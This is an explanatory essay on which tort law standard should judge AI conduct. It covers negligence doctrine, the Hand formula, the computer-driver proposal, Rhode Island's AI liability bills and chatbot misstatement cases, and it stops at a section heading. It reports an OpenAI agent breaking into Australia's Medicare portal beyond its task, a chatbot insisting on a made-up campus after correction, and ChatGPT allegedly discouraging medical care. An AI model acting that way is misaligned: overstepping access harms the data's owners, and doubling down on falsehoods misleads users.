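# Reasonable person, average person or expert: which standard should AI conduct be judged by?

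## How tort law decides whether conduct was good enough

Tort law is the part of civil law that decides when a person or firm that has harmed someone must pay for it. Most claims over accidents are negligence claims, in which the injured person argues that the defendant failed to take the care the law requires. To decide such a claim, a court compares what the defendant did with a required level of care, called the standard of care. For people, that standard is the conduct of the reasonable person, an imagined careful member of the community. Nobody has settled what the standard should be for AI systems. The candidates are a reasonable person, the average person, a trained professional, another AI system and a safer version of the same design. The choice matters because two of these comparisons can give opposite results on the same facts. All of them adapt rules that judges first developed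 for people and ordinary goods.

### Whose conduct is in question

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that, according to the complaint, the advice often came with spiritual guidance and Winters put off care until the embolism was massive. He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. These allegations have not been proven in court. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals.

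Suppose they are all true. A court could examine the answer and ask whether a careful person, or a careful doctor, who heard the same symptoms would have sent Winters to a hospital. It could examine the developer's choices, such as how OpenAI trained the model and tested its medical answers, whether it built in a check for emergencies, and what it told users. It could examine the deployer, the firm that offers the system for a purpose. Here that is also OpenAI, but it could be a clinic that uses another company's model to answer patients on its website at night. Or the court could examine Winters's conduct and ask whether a sensible adult with those symptoms would have relied on a chatbot.

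Judging an AI's answer and judging its design can lead to different conclusions. A developer may test with great care and still release a model that gives one dangerous answer in a million. That answer is bad, even though the design may be as good as the state of the art allowed. Conversely, a developer that did no testing may have a model that, in a particular case, tells a patient exactly what a good doctor would have said. Much of the disagreement about AI liability comes from people judging different things, the act or the design, without saying so.

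Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that if AI is a robot that makes decisions by "itself", only the maker's product liability matters. If it is more like a "fancy calculator", the user remains responsible, as a doctor does for her instruments. He thinks most current tools are more like calculators, and worries that treating them as robots would let professionals escape their duty of care by buying a better computer. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, also wants courts to focus on people rather than the machine, but he means the people who design, test and maintain it. He thinks that talking about unsafe product features lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm.

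### The elements of negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and harm. In American courts the claimant must show that each is more likely true than not. English courts use the same framework.

Duty is usually easy to establish, because modern courts hold that everyone has a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. But a passer-by generally has no duty to rescue a stranger, and nobody has a general duty to stop a third party from doing harm, although a custodial relationship or having made the danger worse can create one. The third-party exception comes up in chatbot cases. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT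 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Breach means that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care. This is the element over which the rival standards for AI compete.

Causation has two parts. The first, factual cause, requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Winters would have to show that a different answer would have led him to see a doctor sooner, and that seeing one sooner would have prevented at least some of his injury. The second, proximate cause, excludes harms too remote or unforeseeable to hold the defendant responsible for. Choi is unpersuaded by the possible defence that the model was itself an independent actor whose unpredictable behaviour broke the chain of causation. The exact manner of an injury does not matter as long as its general nature was foreseeable, and a developer who releases a volatile system without proper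 controls is responsible for doing so. He thinks the developer has a better argument when a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently.

Finally, negligence requires actual harm. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but no one can sue him for negligence. Bodily injury and property damage count as harm, but courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone. So a firm that recklessly releases an untested model owes nothing in negligence until the model causes actual harm.

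### The objective standard

Courts judge breach by what a prudent person would have done, and they do not lower that standard for a defendant who honestly did his best. The classic authority is the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a hay rick near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned. Damp or badly stacked hay can heat up and ignite, and over five weeks Menlove was repeatedly warned that the rick might catch fire. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it". He cut a kind of chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The rick burst into flames, and the fire spread through his barn and stables to the cottages and destroyed them.

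The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to show the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that this standard was too uncertain to serve as a rule. They said the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since he ought not to be liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. The court refused. Chief Justice Tindal replied that the lawyers' own test was the uncertain one, because liability that followed each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He held that the rule was the caution of a man of ordinary prudence, and said that juries had always been able to apply it.

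The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the fuller justification in 1881. He imagined a man born "hasty and awkward" who is always having accidents and hurting himself or his neighbours. Holmes wrote that the courts of heaven will no doubt allow for the man's defects, but his slips trouble his neighbours as much as if they came from guilty neglect. Earthly courts therefore hold him to the common standard, partly because they cannot measure a person's powers and limitations finely. Holmes was more satisfied by a second reason, that people who live together must give up some of their peculiarities for the general welfare. He allowed exceptions for incapacities that anyone can recognise, such as blindness or early childhood.

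On this account, a court looks at outward conduct, and what the defendant was thinking hardly matters. This makes it at least possible to compare an AI system with a careful person. A jury could judge ChatGPT's conduct without a theory of its mind, just as the jury that decided against Menlove did not need a theory of his.

Holmes wrote of the "average man" and the "prudent man" as though they were one person, but they can differ. A prudent driver does not glance at his phone, even if most drivers do. Choi describes the modern standard as the result of a shift from ordinary care (how people usually behave) to reasonable care (how they should behave). The modern standard applies to everyone in the same position, so a racing driver and a teenager with a new licence are held to the same standard on the road. An AI modeller, whether paid or a hobbyist, would have to know what a prudent modeller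 knows, and could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique.

### The Hand formula

The best-known answer to how much caution is enough comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that sits in New York. In January 1944 men from a tug adjusted the lines that held a barge, the *Anna C*, and several others to a Manhattan pier. The lines gave way, six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left twenty-one hours before it broke loose. It sank with its cargo of flour. The tug's side was plainly at fault for the lines. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless and so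 had to bear part of its own loss.

Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. To leave out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, states the modern reading more exactly by considering a single precaution that the defendant did not take. P is the increase in the probability of harm from omitting that precaution, and L is the expected cost to society if the harm occurs.

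A hypothetical health chatbot that doesn't check for emergency symptoms has a 3% chance each year of contributing to one grave injury, which would cost $5 million. A filter that spots such symptoms and tells the user to call an ambulance would lower the chance to 1%. P is the reduction, 2 percentage points, so P × L is $100,000. If the filter costs $40,000 a year, the developer is negligent to leave it out. Once the filter is installed, hiring night-time reviewers for $60,000 would lower the chance from 1% to 0.5%. This would save only $25,000 in expected harm, so the developer is not negligent if it doesn't hire them, and a patient injured despite the filter recovers nothing in negligence.

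The burden includes more than money. Hand observed that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and a filter that sends everyone with heartburn to an emergency room also imposes burdens, most of which never appear in the developer's accounts. All three variables depend on the circumstances. A barge is more likely to break loose in a storm, and more likely to do damage in a crowded harbour. The court held only that, with barges constantly moving in and out during the short January days of wartime, the owner should have had a bargee aboard in daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner therefore recovered only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

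Hand put no figures into his formula and offered the algebra to make the idea clearer. Later economists of law turned the formula into a definition of reasonableness. Their main opponents, who draw on Kant, hold that imposing a significant risk on others without their consent is unreasonable, and the stricter among them add that the burden of avoiding the risk is irrelevant. The dispute has limited practical effect, since juries usually decide what was reasonable, and in Jaeger's experiments lay people gave the probability of harm more weight than the formula does.

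An AI developer can measure risk through repeated trials in a way that a barge owner cannot. It can put the same description of chest pain to a model ten thousand times and count the bad answers. This gives an error rate, but not P, the probability of harm, because many users will ignore a bad answer or come to no harm from it.

### What custom proves

Defendants often argue that they did what everyone in their trade does, but a court can still find them negligent. Judge Learned Hand addressed this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey and two barges sank. Radio weather reports from Arlington had led other tows to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs missed the reports because the only radios aboard belonged to the crews and were not working.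 Only one company on the coast routinely equipped its tugs with radios, but Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and courts must in the end decide what is required.

The case is a little weaker as a precedent than its fame suggests. Hand himself noted that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so the court did not have to overrule a uniform practice. But later courts have adopted the broad principle, and custom is now evidence that either side can use. A plaintiff can use it to show that a precaution was known and feasible, and a defendant who followed it can use that to show due care, but it does not settle the matter for either. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*,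 surveyed reported American decisions on technology and found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and rarely treat non-compliance as enough by itself.

Custom should count for less with AI because an industry's customs deserve weight to the extent that they reflect experience, and the AI industry has little so far. Frameworks for AI exist, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, but they were written before the stable engineering practice and accident record that usually come first. A developer who follows them can offer that as evidence to a jury but could still be found liable. According to Choi, a reasonable developer cannot use a lagging industry as an excuse, but need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

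### Professionals, products and strict liability

Courts relax the rule about custom for professions such as medicine and law. Under the professional standard, a doctor must use the care of a competent member of the profession. Traditionally, the profession's accepted practice determines what that care is, and expert witnesses explain it to the jury. Where a profession has several schools of thought, a practitioner who follows a minority school can still meet the standard. A professional standard for AI could judge what the AI does, for example by comparing a chatbot's medical answer with a doctor's. It could also judge the people who design the AI, by treating AI engineers as a profession and comparing their methods with those of other engineers. Choi thinks this second approach may suit a field where practices are still changing fast.

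Product liability makes a maker or seller liable for harm caused by a defect in a product. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in a single unit, such as a soda bottle that explodes, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, which courts identify either by comparing the product with a feasible safer design or by asking what consumers would expect. The third kind is a failure to warn. Formally, product liability law judges the product rather than the maker's care, but in practice the tests for design defects have moved close to negligence. Plaintiffs can also plead product liability and negligence together. Gibson (2026), in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, describes three suits that do so, filed against OpenAI that October by the group Tech Justice Law.

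Under full strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The traditional example is a landowner who keeps something likely to do damage if it escapes, such as water in a reservoir. In the chatbot example, a developer that had installed the filter would owe nothing under negligence for the remaining 1% risk, but under strict liability it would expect to pay 1% of $5 million, or $50,000 a year. Supporters say this forces whoever knows most about a danger to act on that knowledge. Choi answers that if developers do not know how to prevent the harms at a reasonable cost, they have no such knowledge to act on, and the liability is only a penalty. He adds that people who think AI is not ready for release at all may want a penalty.

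### Where AI strains these categories

A chatbot that answers a man with chest pain is doing what a nurse on a telephone line does, so it is natural to compare it with the nurse, whereas nobody compares a toaster that starts a fire with a careful cook. Yet the chatbot also looks like a product, because a company sells it in the same form to millions of people, and like a service, because the company runs and updates it daily. Courts have not settled which it is. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death after he used a companion chatbot, a federal court let the main claims go forward in May 2025. Hurwitz and Lu note that the parties had reportedly settled by January 2026, so no appeals court will decide the question in that case.

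Foreseeability is the next difficulty, because the makers of a language model cannot predict each sentence it will produce. Selbst argues that users face a similar problem. A doctor may consult a diagnostic system precisely because it finds patterns she cannot see, but then she has no good way to tell its mistakes from its insights. He points out that no theory of negligence holds someone liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented. The tools could reduce the total number of injuries while leaving the people they still injure with nobody to sue. Choi's point about the general nature of a harm answers this problem better for developers than for users. A medical chatbot will almost certainly give somebody dangerous advice at some point, and its maker can estimate how often this will happen, but a doctor treating one patient has only a single recommendation and must decide whether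 to trust it.

An AI system has no intentions and no money. The lack of intentions is mostly not a problem under the objective standard, which was designed to judge conduct without considering them. The lack of money is a harder problem. When an employee is careless in the course of the job, the employer shares the liability, so a court can judge the employee's act and make the firm pay. No established rule makes a firm liable in this way for an AI model's conduct. A court that found ChatGPT's answer worse than a careful person's would still need a reason to hold the developer, the deployer or the user liable.

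## The reasonable person: asking of AI the care we ask of people

The simplest proposal is to hold an AI system to the standard that courts already apply to people, and to make a firm pay when its system falls short. Suppose a driverless taxi runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. If a human driver had done this, the cyclist would have an easy claim in negligence, and her injury is the same when a computer is driving. If the taxi company could lower the care it owes her by replacing its drivers with software, she would bear some of the losses from a change she had no say in.

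The standard is also cheap to apply. Most jurors drive, and a video of the junction would show them whether the light was red. They would not need to know why the software missed it. In a design defect claim, the cyclist's lawyers would usually have to find the fault in the driving system and show that a safer design was feasible. They would have to hire engineers and fight for access to code and training data, which could cost more than a claim for a broken leg is worth. The reasonable person standard also has no fixed list of duties, so a court can apply it to tasks that no legislature has considered. The researcher Sunayana Rane has suggested it as a guide for AI research as well.

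None of this explains why a manufacturer should be liable for what its software did on the road. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' carelessness does not cover software, so supporters of the human standard have had to propose a new rule, usually a statute.

### The computer driver

The most detailed proposal concerns cars. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023), a law professor and an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, ask American legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver". The category is a legal fiction. The law would treat a driving system, though it is a machine, as a driver who owes other road users a duty of care. If the system drove negligently and harmed someone, the victim could bring a negligence claim against the manufacturer.

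Under the test for breach in Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a judge or jury asks whether the computer driver took less care than would be expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, explains that the manufacturer pays because it is the party that needs an incentive to build safe driving systems. The manufacturer also keeps the defences that a human driver would have, so a court could reduce the damages of an injured cyclist who was riding at night without lights. Everyday crashes would stay in the ordinary law of negligence, and product liability would return to its more usual role.

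Treating a self-driving system as a driver is constitutionally convenient in the United States because it leaves power over liability with the states. The federal government regulates vehicle equipment, while the states regulate drivers, licences and liability for accidents. Treating the system only as equipment starts to shift power over liability to the federal government.

Many cars share the driving with a person, so the proposal needs rules for who is responsible at each moment. Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, distinguish testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes. The difficulty is mostly in supervisory mode, where the car drives and a human watches the road, because the manufacturer can blame the human for failing to catch the computer's mistake. Koopman warns against using the person as a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the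 blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Under his two rules, the car must effectively monitor whether the driver is paying attention, and the driver must intervene when a person in that seat could reasonably be expected to know it was necessary. When the car hands back control, a driver who has been reading needs time to look up and make sense of the traffic. Koopman and Widen would therefore set a period during the takeover in which the human cannot be contributorily negligent, so that a manufacturer could not escape liability by returning control moments before a crash.

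Koopman explicitly uses a reasonable driver as the benchmark, not an average one. An average over all driving includes people who are drunk, half asleep or texting, so a system could beat it and still drive worse than most sober people who are watching the road. A good average doesn't excuse a bad act either. A woman with thirty years of clean driving who runs a red light is negligent, and her record is no defence. The same goes for a fleet that has half as many crashes per mile as human drivers, if one of its cars runs a light and hits a cyclist. Koopman and Widen's criteria for a safe enough automated vehicle include a total risk no worse than that of human drivers, the avoidance of negligent driving, and not shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. A fleet could meet the first criterion and fail another, for instance by having fewer crashes but hitting more pedestrians. Britain's Automated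 Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a careful and competent driver as its standard, rather than an average one.

One objection is that an attentive human is too low a standard for a computer driver, which never drinks or gets tired and may have sensors that work in the dark. A car might detect a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road from two hundred metres away, but fail to brake because of a software fault. If a careful person would not have seen him in time, the car did nothing wrong by the human standard. Tort law partly answers this objection. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, courts take above-average skill or knowledge into account, so a driver who did see the pedestrian cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others would not have. A court could reason in the same way about the sensors, and count what the car detected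 among the "circumstances". If it refused, the pedestrian could still bring a product liability claim. The objection is therefore only a limited problem for Widen and Koopman, who treat the human driver as a minimum. People who want the standard to rise with the technology look to other comparisons, such as Ryan Abbott's proposal to judge machines against machines.

Another worry is that the law now requires more than reasonable care from drivers. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of an experienced driver, which no learner can meet. Lord Denning said that she was not morally at fault, but that the loss should fall on her because she was insured. In *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), a judge held a man liable for a crash even though a stroke had clouded his mind without his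 realising it. The Court of Appeal relaxed this approach somewhat in *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), excusing a lorry driver whose undiagnosed illness had impaired him. But even good drivers have lapses, and when a lapse causes a crash, the driver's usual carefulness is no defence.

Holding AI to "the same care as people" could therefore come close to strict liability on the road. This treats manufacturers no less fairly than human drivers, and they can insure at least as easily as a learner driver can. But it weakens the claim that manufacturers would pay only when they had done something wrong, because a jury that looks only at the driving may find it negligent even though no known test would have revealed the software error.

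### Agents without intentions

Many legal rules outside driving depend on what the defendant knew or meant. An American politician who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) think today's AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, companies could escape it by having a program speak for them.

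Ayres and Balkin would borrow two techniques that the law already uses for people and corporations. One is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to ignore intentions and apply an objective standard of behaviour, as negligence law has done since *Vaughan v. Menlove*. In either case the liability falls on people and firms, because Ayres and Balkin do not regard the program as a responsible actor. A firm that uses an AI program is roughly in the position of an employer, liable for what its agent does on its behalf and for careless training and supervision. They hold that, in general, substituting an AI agent for a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care. A firm that uses AI in a position of special trust, such as managing a client's affairs, would owe the highest level of care, as it would if its staff did the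 work.

The law sometimes judges people by a softer, subjective test, mostly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state cannot convict someone for online threats unless he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. The court worried that people who were unsure what the law allowed would keep lawful opinions to themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no political liberty and does not censor itself out of fear. But its developer may censor it out of fear. A company that faced liability for every false sentence might make its model refuse to discuss living people at all. Ayres and Balkin's remedy meets much of this concern, since it requires reasonable safeguards rather than an error-free model.

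On defamation, Ayres and Balkin also reject a direct comparison between the AI and a person doing the same job. The law expects a journalist to investigate before publishing, but a language model generates text by prediction and does not investigate. They therefore compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless author. The designers must take reasonable care in choosing training material, build filters, test the system and keep updating it. The essay thus strongly supports objective standards, but only partly supports asking what a careful human would have said.

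One difficulty with this standard is that machines make mistakes that people don't. A careful person may misremember a date but will not supply a detailed list of crimes that never happened. Such errors nearly always look negligent when judged against human conduct. Suppose a medical model gives one bizarre answer for every ten ordinary slips a human nurse would make, and each error is equally harmful. A jury might condemn the model's one error while forgiving several of the nurse's. That would push developers to remove the strange errors first, whether or not those do the most harm.

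Developers may argue that they could not have foreseen such an odd error. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, rejects this defence when it rests only on how novel or obscure the path to the injury was, because the defence puts responsibility in the wrong place. This fits the ordinary rule that only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable.

The premise that AI systems lack intentions may need revising. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular rule, without making the AI a legal person.

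### Rhode Island's bill

In early 2025, two Rhode Island legislators, Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson, introduced bills to write the human standard into statute. Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) describes S 358 in the Senate and H 5224 in the House as the same legislation.

The House text, Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), combines fault and strict liability in an unusual way. A court would first ask whether an adult human of sound mind who did what the AI system did would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. If so, and if the conduct caused the injury, the developer would be liable however carefully it had built the system. An employer is in much the same position when an employee is careless at work.

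The bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and certain models derived from them. It protected only people who were not using the model, and it excluded defamation. It did not apply if the user, or a firm that had modified the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. If a tort required a mental state, the court would presume that the AI had it if a person acting the same way would have had it. The developer could offer evidence against the presumption but could not argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

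A developer would have two defences. It could prove that the system met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function, presumably radiologists in the case of a model that reads X-rays. Or it could prove a "capabilities failure", in which the system did its job worse than the user expected but in a way that would not have been a tort if a person had done it. An example might be a wrong flood forecast when no careful person would have done better.

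Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, defended the bill in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (Weil, 2025). He argues that under ordinary negligence, courts would look for a well-established safety technique that the developer had failed to use. But many leading researchers think that making powerful AI safe will take major technical breakthroughs. If they are right, a developer could use every established technique, release a dangerous system anyway and owe its victims nothing. Judging the AI's act instead closes this gap, because the victim no longer has to name the precaution that the developer missed.

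According to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025), a committee recommended on 18 March 2025 that S 358 be held for further study, and the bill was dead by 20 June. Carson and three colleagues introduced a successor, H 8052, in February 2026. Its text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), drops the size threshold and extends protection to users, but it also makes meeting the human standard an absolute defence, even against claims under the common law and existing statutes.

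That change strengthens the complaint that human care is too low a bar. Under the 2025 version, a developer whose system met the human standard escaped only the new strict liability, and the victim could still sue over careless design. Under the 2026 version, the developer of the car that detected the pedestrian and failed to brake might owe nothing, because no human would have seen him. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) records that on 26 March 2026 a committee recommended holding this bill for further study too.

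In *HB 8052*, Gilrein (2026) makes the technology industry's case against the successor bill on behalf of the trade group TechNet. He objects that no human standard of care covers everything a general-purpose model can do. This is true, but the bill doesn't need one, because it applies the standard only to the function the model was performing when it caused the injury, and people have performed most such functions before. He also says that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety. That is hard to reconcile with the bill, since a developer whose model committed fewer torts would pay less, and one that proved its model had met the human standard would pay nothing. His point about open models is better. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to adapt could be liable after a stranger modified it, as long as the stranger was not negligent, even though the developer had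 no control over the result.

### What chatbots tell people

Courts have decided several cases about false statements by chatbots, though under quite different rules. The best known is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, so the airline refused him a refund. Air Canada then argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea.

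In *Moffatt*, the tribunal judged Air Canada's conduct under the law of negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages. It also refused to blame Moffatt for failing to check one part of the website against another. Because Air Canada had supplied no information about the nature of its chatbot, the tribunal had no evidence of how the airline had tested it, and in practice the wrong answer was enough to prove carelessness.

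DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a wider trend towards treating companies as if they were strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. It discusses the Canadian decision alongside one from May 2026, in which a court in Hamm, Germany, held two cosmetic doctors responsible under unfair competition law after a chatbot falsely described them as specialists. California has legislated against the excuse that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, enacted in 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault, and the standard of care is unchanged.

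The German ruling on Google's AI summaries did not apply a test of care. A Munich publisher and its subsidiary complained about the AI overview that appeared when someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, linking the publishers to companies with which they had no connection. On 28 May 2026 a regional court, LG München I (2026), prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims. None of the web pages cited in the overview had made the connection, so the court treated it as Google's own statement. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

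The order rested on sections 1004 and 823 of the German Civil Code, which let a person stop an unlawful interference with protected rights, and the court noted that fault is irrelevant to such claims. It did not ask whether a careful editor would have written the summary, or whether Google had tested its model properly. The court considered how a sensible average user would read the summary, but only to help decide whether Google seemed to be taking responsibility for the content. Google argued that users know they should check the links. The judges answered that authors are not normally freed from liability for a statement because readers can disprove it.

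The ruling is an interim one by a court of first instance, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. Four days after the ruling, a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in a case about trade marks and unfair competition. The court thought that users understand such summaries as information drawn from other websites, and declined to attribute them to the search provider, as *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) explains.

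After *Moffatt*, the closest of these cases to ordinary negligence comes from China. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked an AI application about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When he corrected it, it insisted that the campus was real and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It conceded the error only after he showed it the university's own admissions information, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026). Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

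The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court applied the general rule of fault in Article 1165 of the Chinese Civil Code and judged the provider's conduct. It refused to apply strict product liability, reasoning that generative AI is a service without stable qualities that anyone could inspect. The provider had to warn users prominently about the system's limits and use the industry's standard technical measures to make the system as reliable as the market average. It had done both. The court said it would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare or emotional companionship. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that Liang had also shown no actual harm, because the false information had not affected his later decisions.

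A court that judged the answer itself would have found a breach, because a careful admissions adviser does not make up a campus, let alone insist that it exists after being corrected. Liang would still have lost for lack of harm, but a student who missed a deadline because of the answer might win under this approach and lose under the court's. The market-average test also gives the industry's habits more weight than Judge Hand allowed in *The T.J. Hooper*. On the promised compensation, the court held that the application could not make a binding promise itself and was not the company's agent. Ayres and Balkin start from the opposite presumption and would bind a firm to contracts that its AI agent makes on its behalf.

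### An agent in a government portal

Chatbots mostly cause harm through what people do with their answers, whereas an AI agent can act directly on other computers. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect agents to become increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them, and want developers to design them to obey the law. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's November 2026 article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

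To apply the human standard, a court would ask what a reasonable employee with the same instructions would have done. If the instruction were to collect statistics on medical claims, and some of the figures were behind an access control, she would look for a public version, then ask the agency for access or go back to her manager. She would understand without being told that a request for statistics does not include permission to break in. If she found herself inside by accident, she would leave without copying anything and report it that day. An agent that continued collecting data once inside would fall short of this standard at several points, and a jury could see this from a log of its actions without any account of how the model works.

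The answer depends heavily on the instructions. If her manager had asked her to test the portal's defences, and had the agency's consent, breaking in would be her job. If the manager had said only to get the figures by any means necessary, a reasonable employee would still refuse to commit a crime, but the manager would share the blame. A user who gave an agent that order would share it too. The late notification is a separate matter because telling the government was a job for people at OpenAI. A court would compare their delay with what a reasonable company would have done.

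Even a clear breach of the standard might not lead to compensation, because, according to the prime minister, there was little actual harm. Since June 2025 Australians have also been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless. If the agent had exposed somebody's medical records, that person would have to show that people at OpenAI were reckless, or persuade a court to attribute a state of mind to the agent, as Ayres and Balkin propose.

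## The average person: comparing harm rates

Koopman rejects the average driver as a benchmark, but other writers favor an average. This can mean that a car may do whatever most drivers would have done at the same junction, or that its harm rate, such as crashes per million miles, must be no worse than people's. The first standard applies to single acts, whereas a harm rate combines thousands of trips and doesn't show how any one of them went.

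Comparing an AI's conduct with the average person's can give a different result from comparing their harm rates. Where most drivers do 35 in a 30 mph zone, a car doing 35 is behaving typically, whatever its crash rate. A car that passes every parked van at walking pace behaves like almost no human driver, yet it may injure fewer people. The typical driver may also be much safer than the average rate suggests, because a few dangerous drivers pull the average up. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 have 2 crashes per million miles, the other 10 have 22, and all drive the same distance. The rate for the whole group is 4, so a self-driving car with a rate of 3 would beat the average and still be worse than nine drivers in ten.

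Courts already treat typical conduct, like custom in *The T.J. Hooper*, as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. Whether ordinary people think "reasonable" means "average" is a separate question. The new proposals for AI would compare its rate of harm with the average person's.

### The case for counting

Police and insurers already record crashes, and a company that runs a fleet of self-driving cars knows how far they have driven. A court could compare the fleet's crash rate per mile with the average human driver's without finding out why the software failed.

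Rates also track total harm. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimates in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) that about 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. If a system with a 10% lower death rate had done all that driving, about 3,700 fewer people would have died. But the system would still have killed about 33,000 people, some of them in crashes that any sober driver would have avoided. Making its developer pay for all those deaths might keep it off the road. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) describes a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, which modelled the choice between deploying such cars early and waiting for better ones over thirty years. In the model, deploying cars that were only somewhat better than people saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% better.

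The proviso about travel matters, though. A fleet that halves the crash rate but triples the miles driven causes half as many crashes again.

### Diamantis's combined rate

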